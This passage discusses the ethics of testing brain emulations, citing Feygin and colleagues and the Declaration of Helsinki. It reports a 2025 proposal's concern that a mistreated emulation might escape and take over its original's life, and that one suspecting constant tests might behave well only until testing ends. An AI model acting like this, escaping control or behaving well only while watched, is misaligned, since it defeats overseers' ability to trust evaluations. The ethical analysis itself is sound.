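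If the principle applies to humans too, researchers could do to an emulated accountant only what an ethics committee would let them do to the accountant herself. Feygin and colleagues suggest that the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets ethical standards for medical research on people, would arguably cover research on an emulation. An ethics committee might well allow a brief deception that is explained afterwards, but it would not allow what happens to Emma. Developers who followed this rule would therefore have to release emulations with less evidence about their values, or not release them.

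Cruel tests could also damage the values they are meant to check. According to the 2025 proposal, an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over its original's life. An emulation that discovered how often its makers had lied to it might stop trusting them, as the original person probably would have. If it suspected that every situation was a test, its good behaviour would no longer be much evidence of good values, because someone with bad values could behave just as well until the tests ended.
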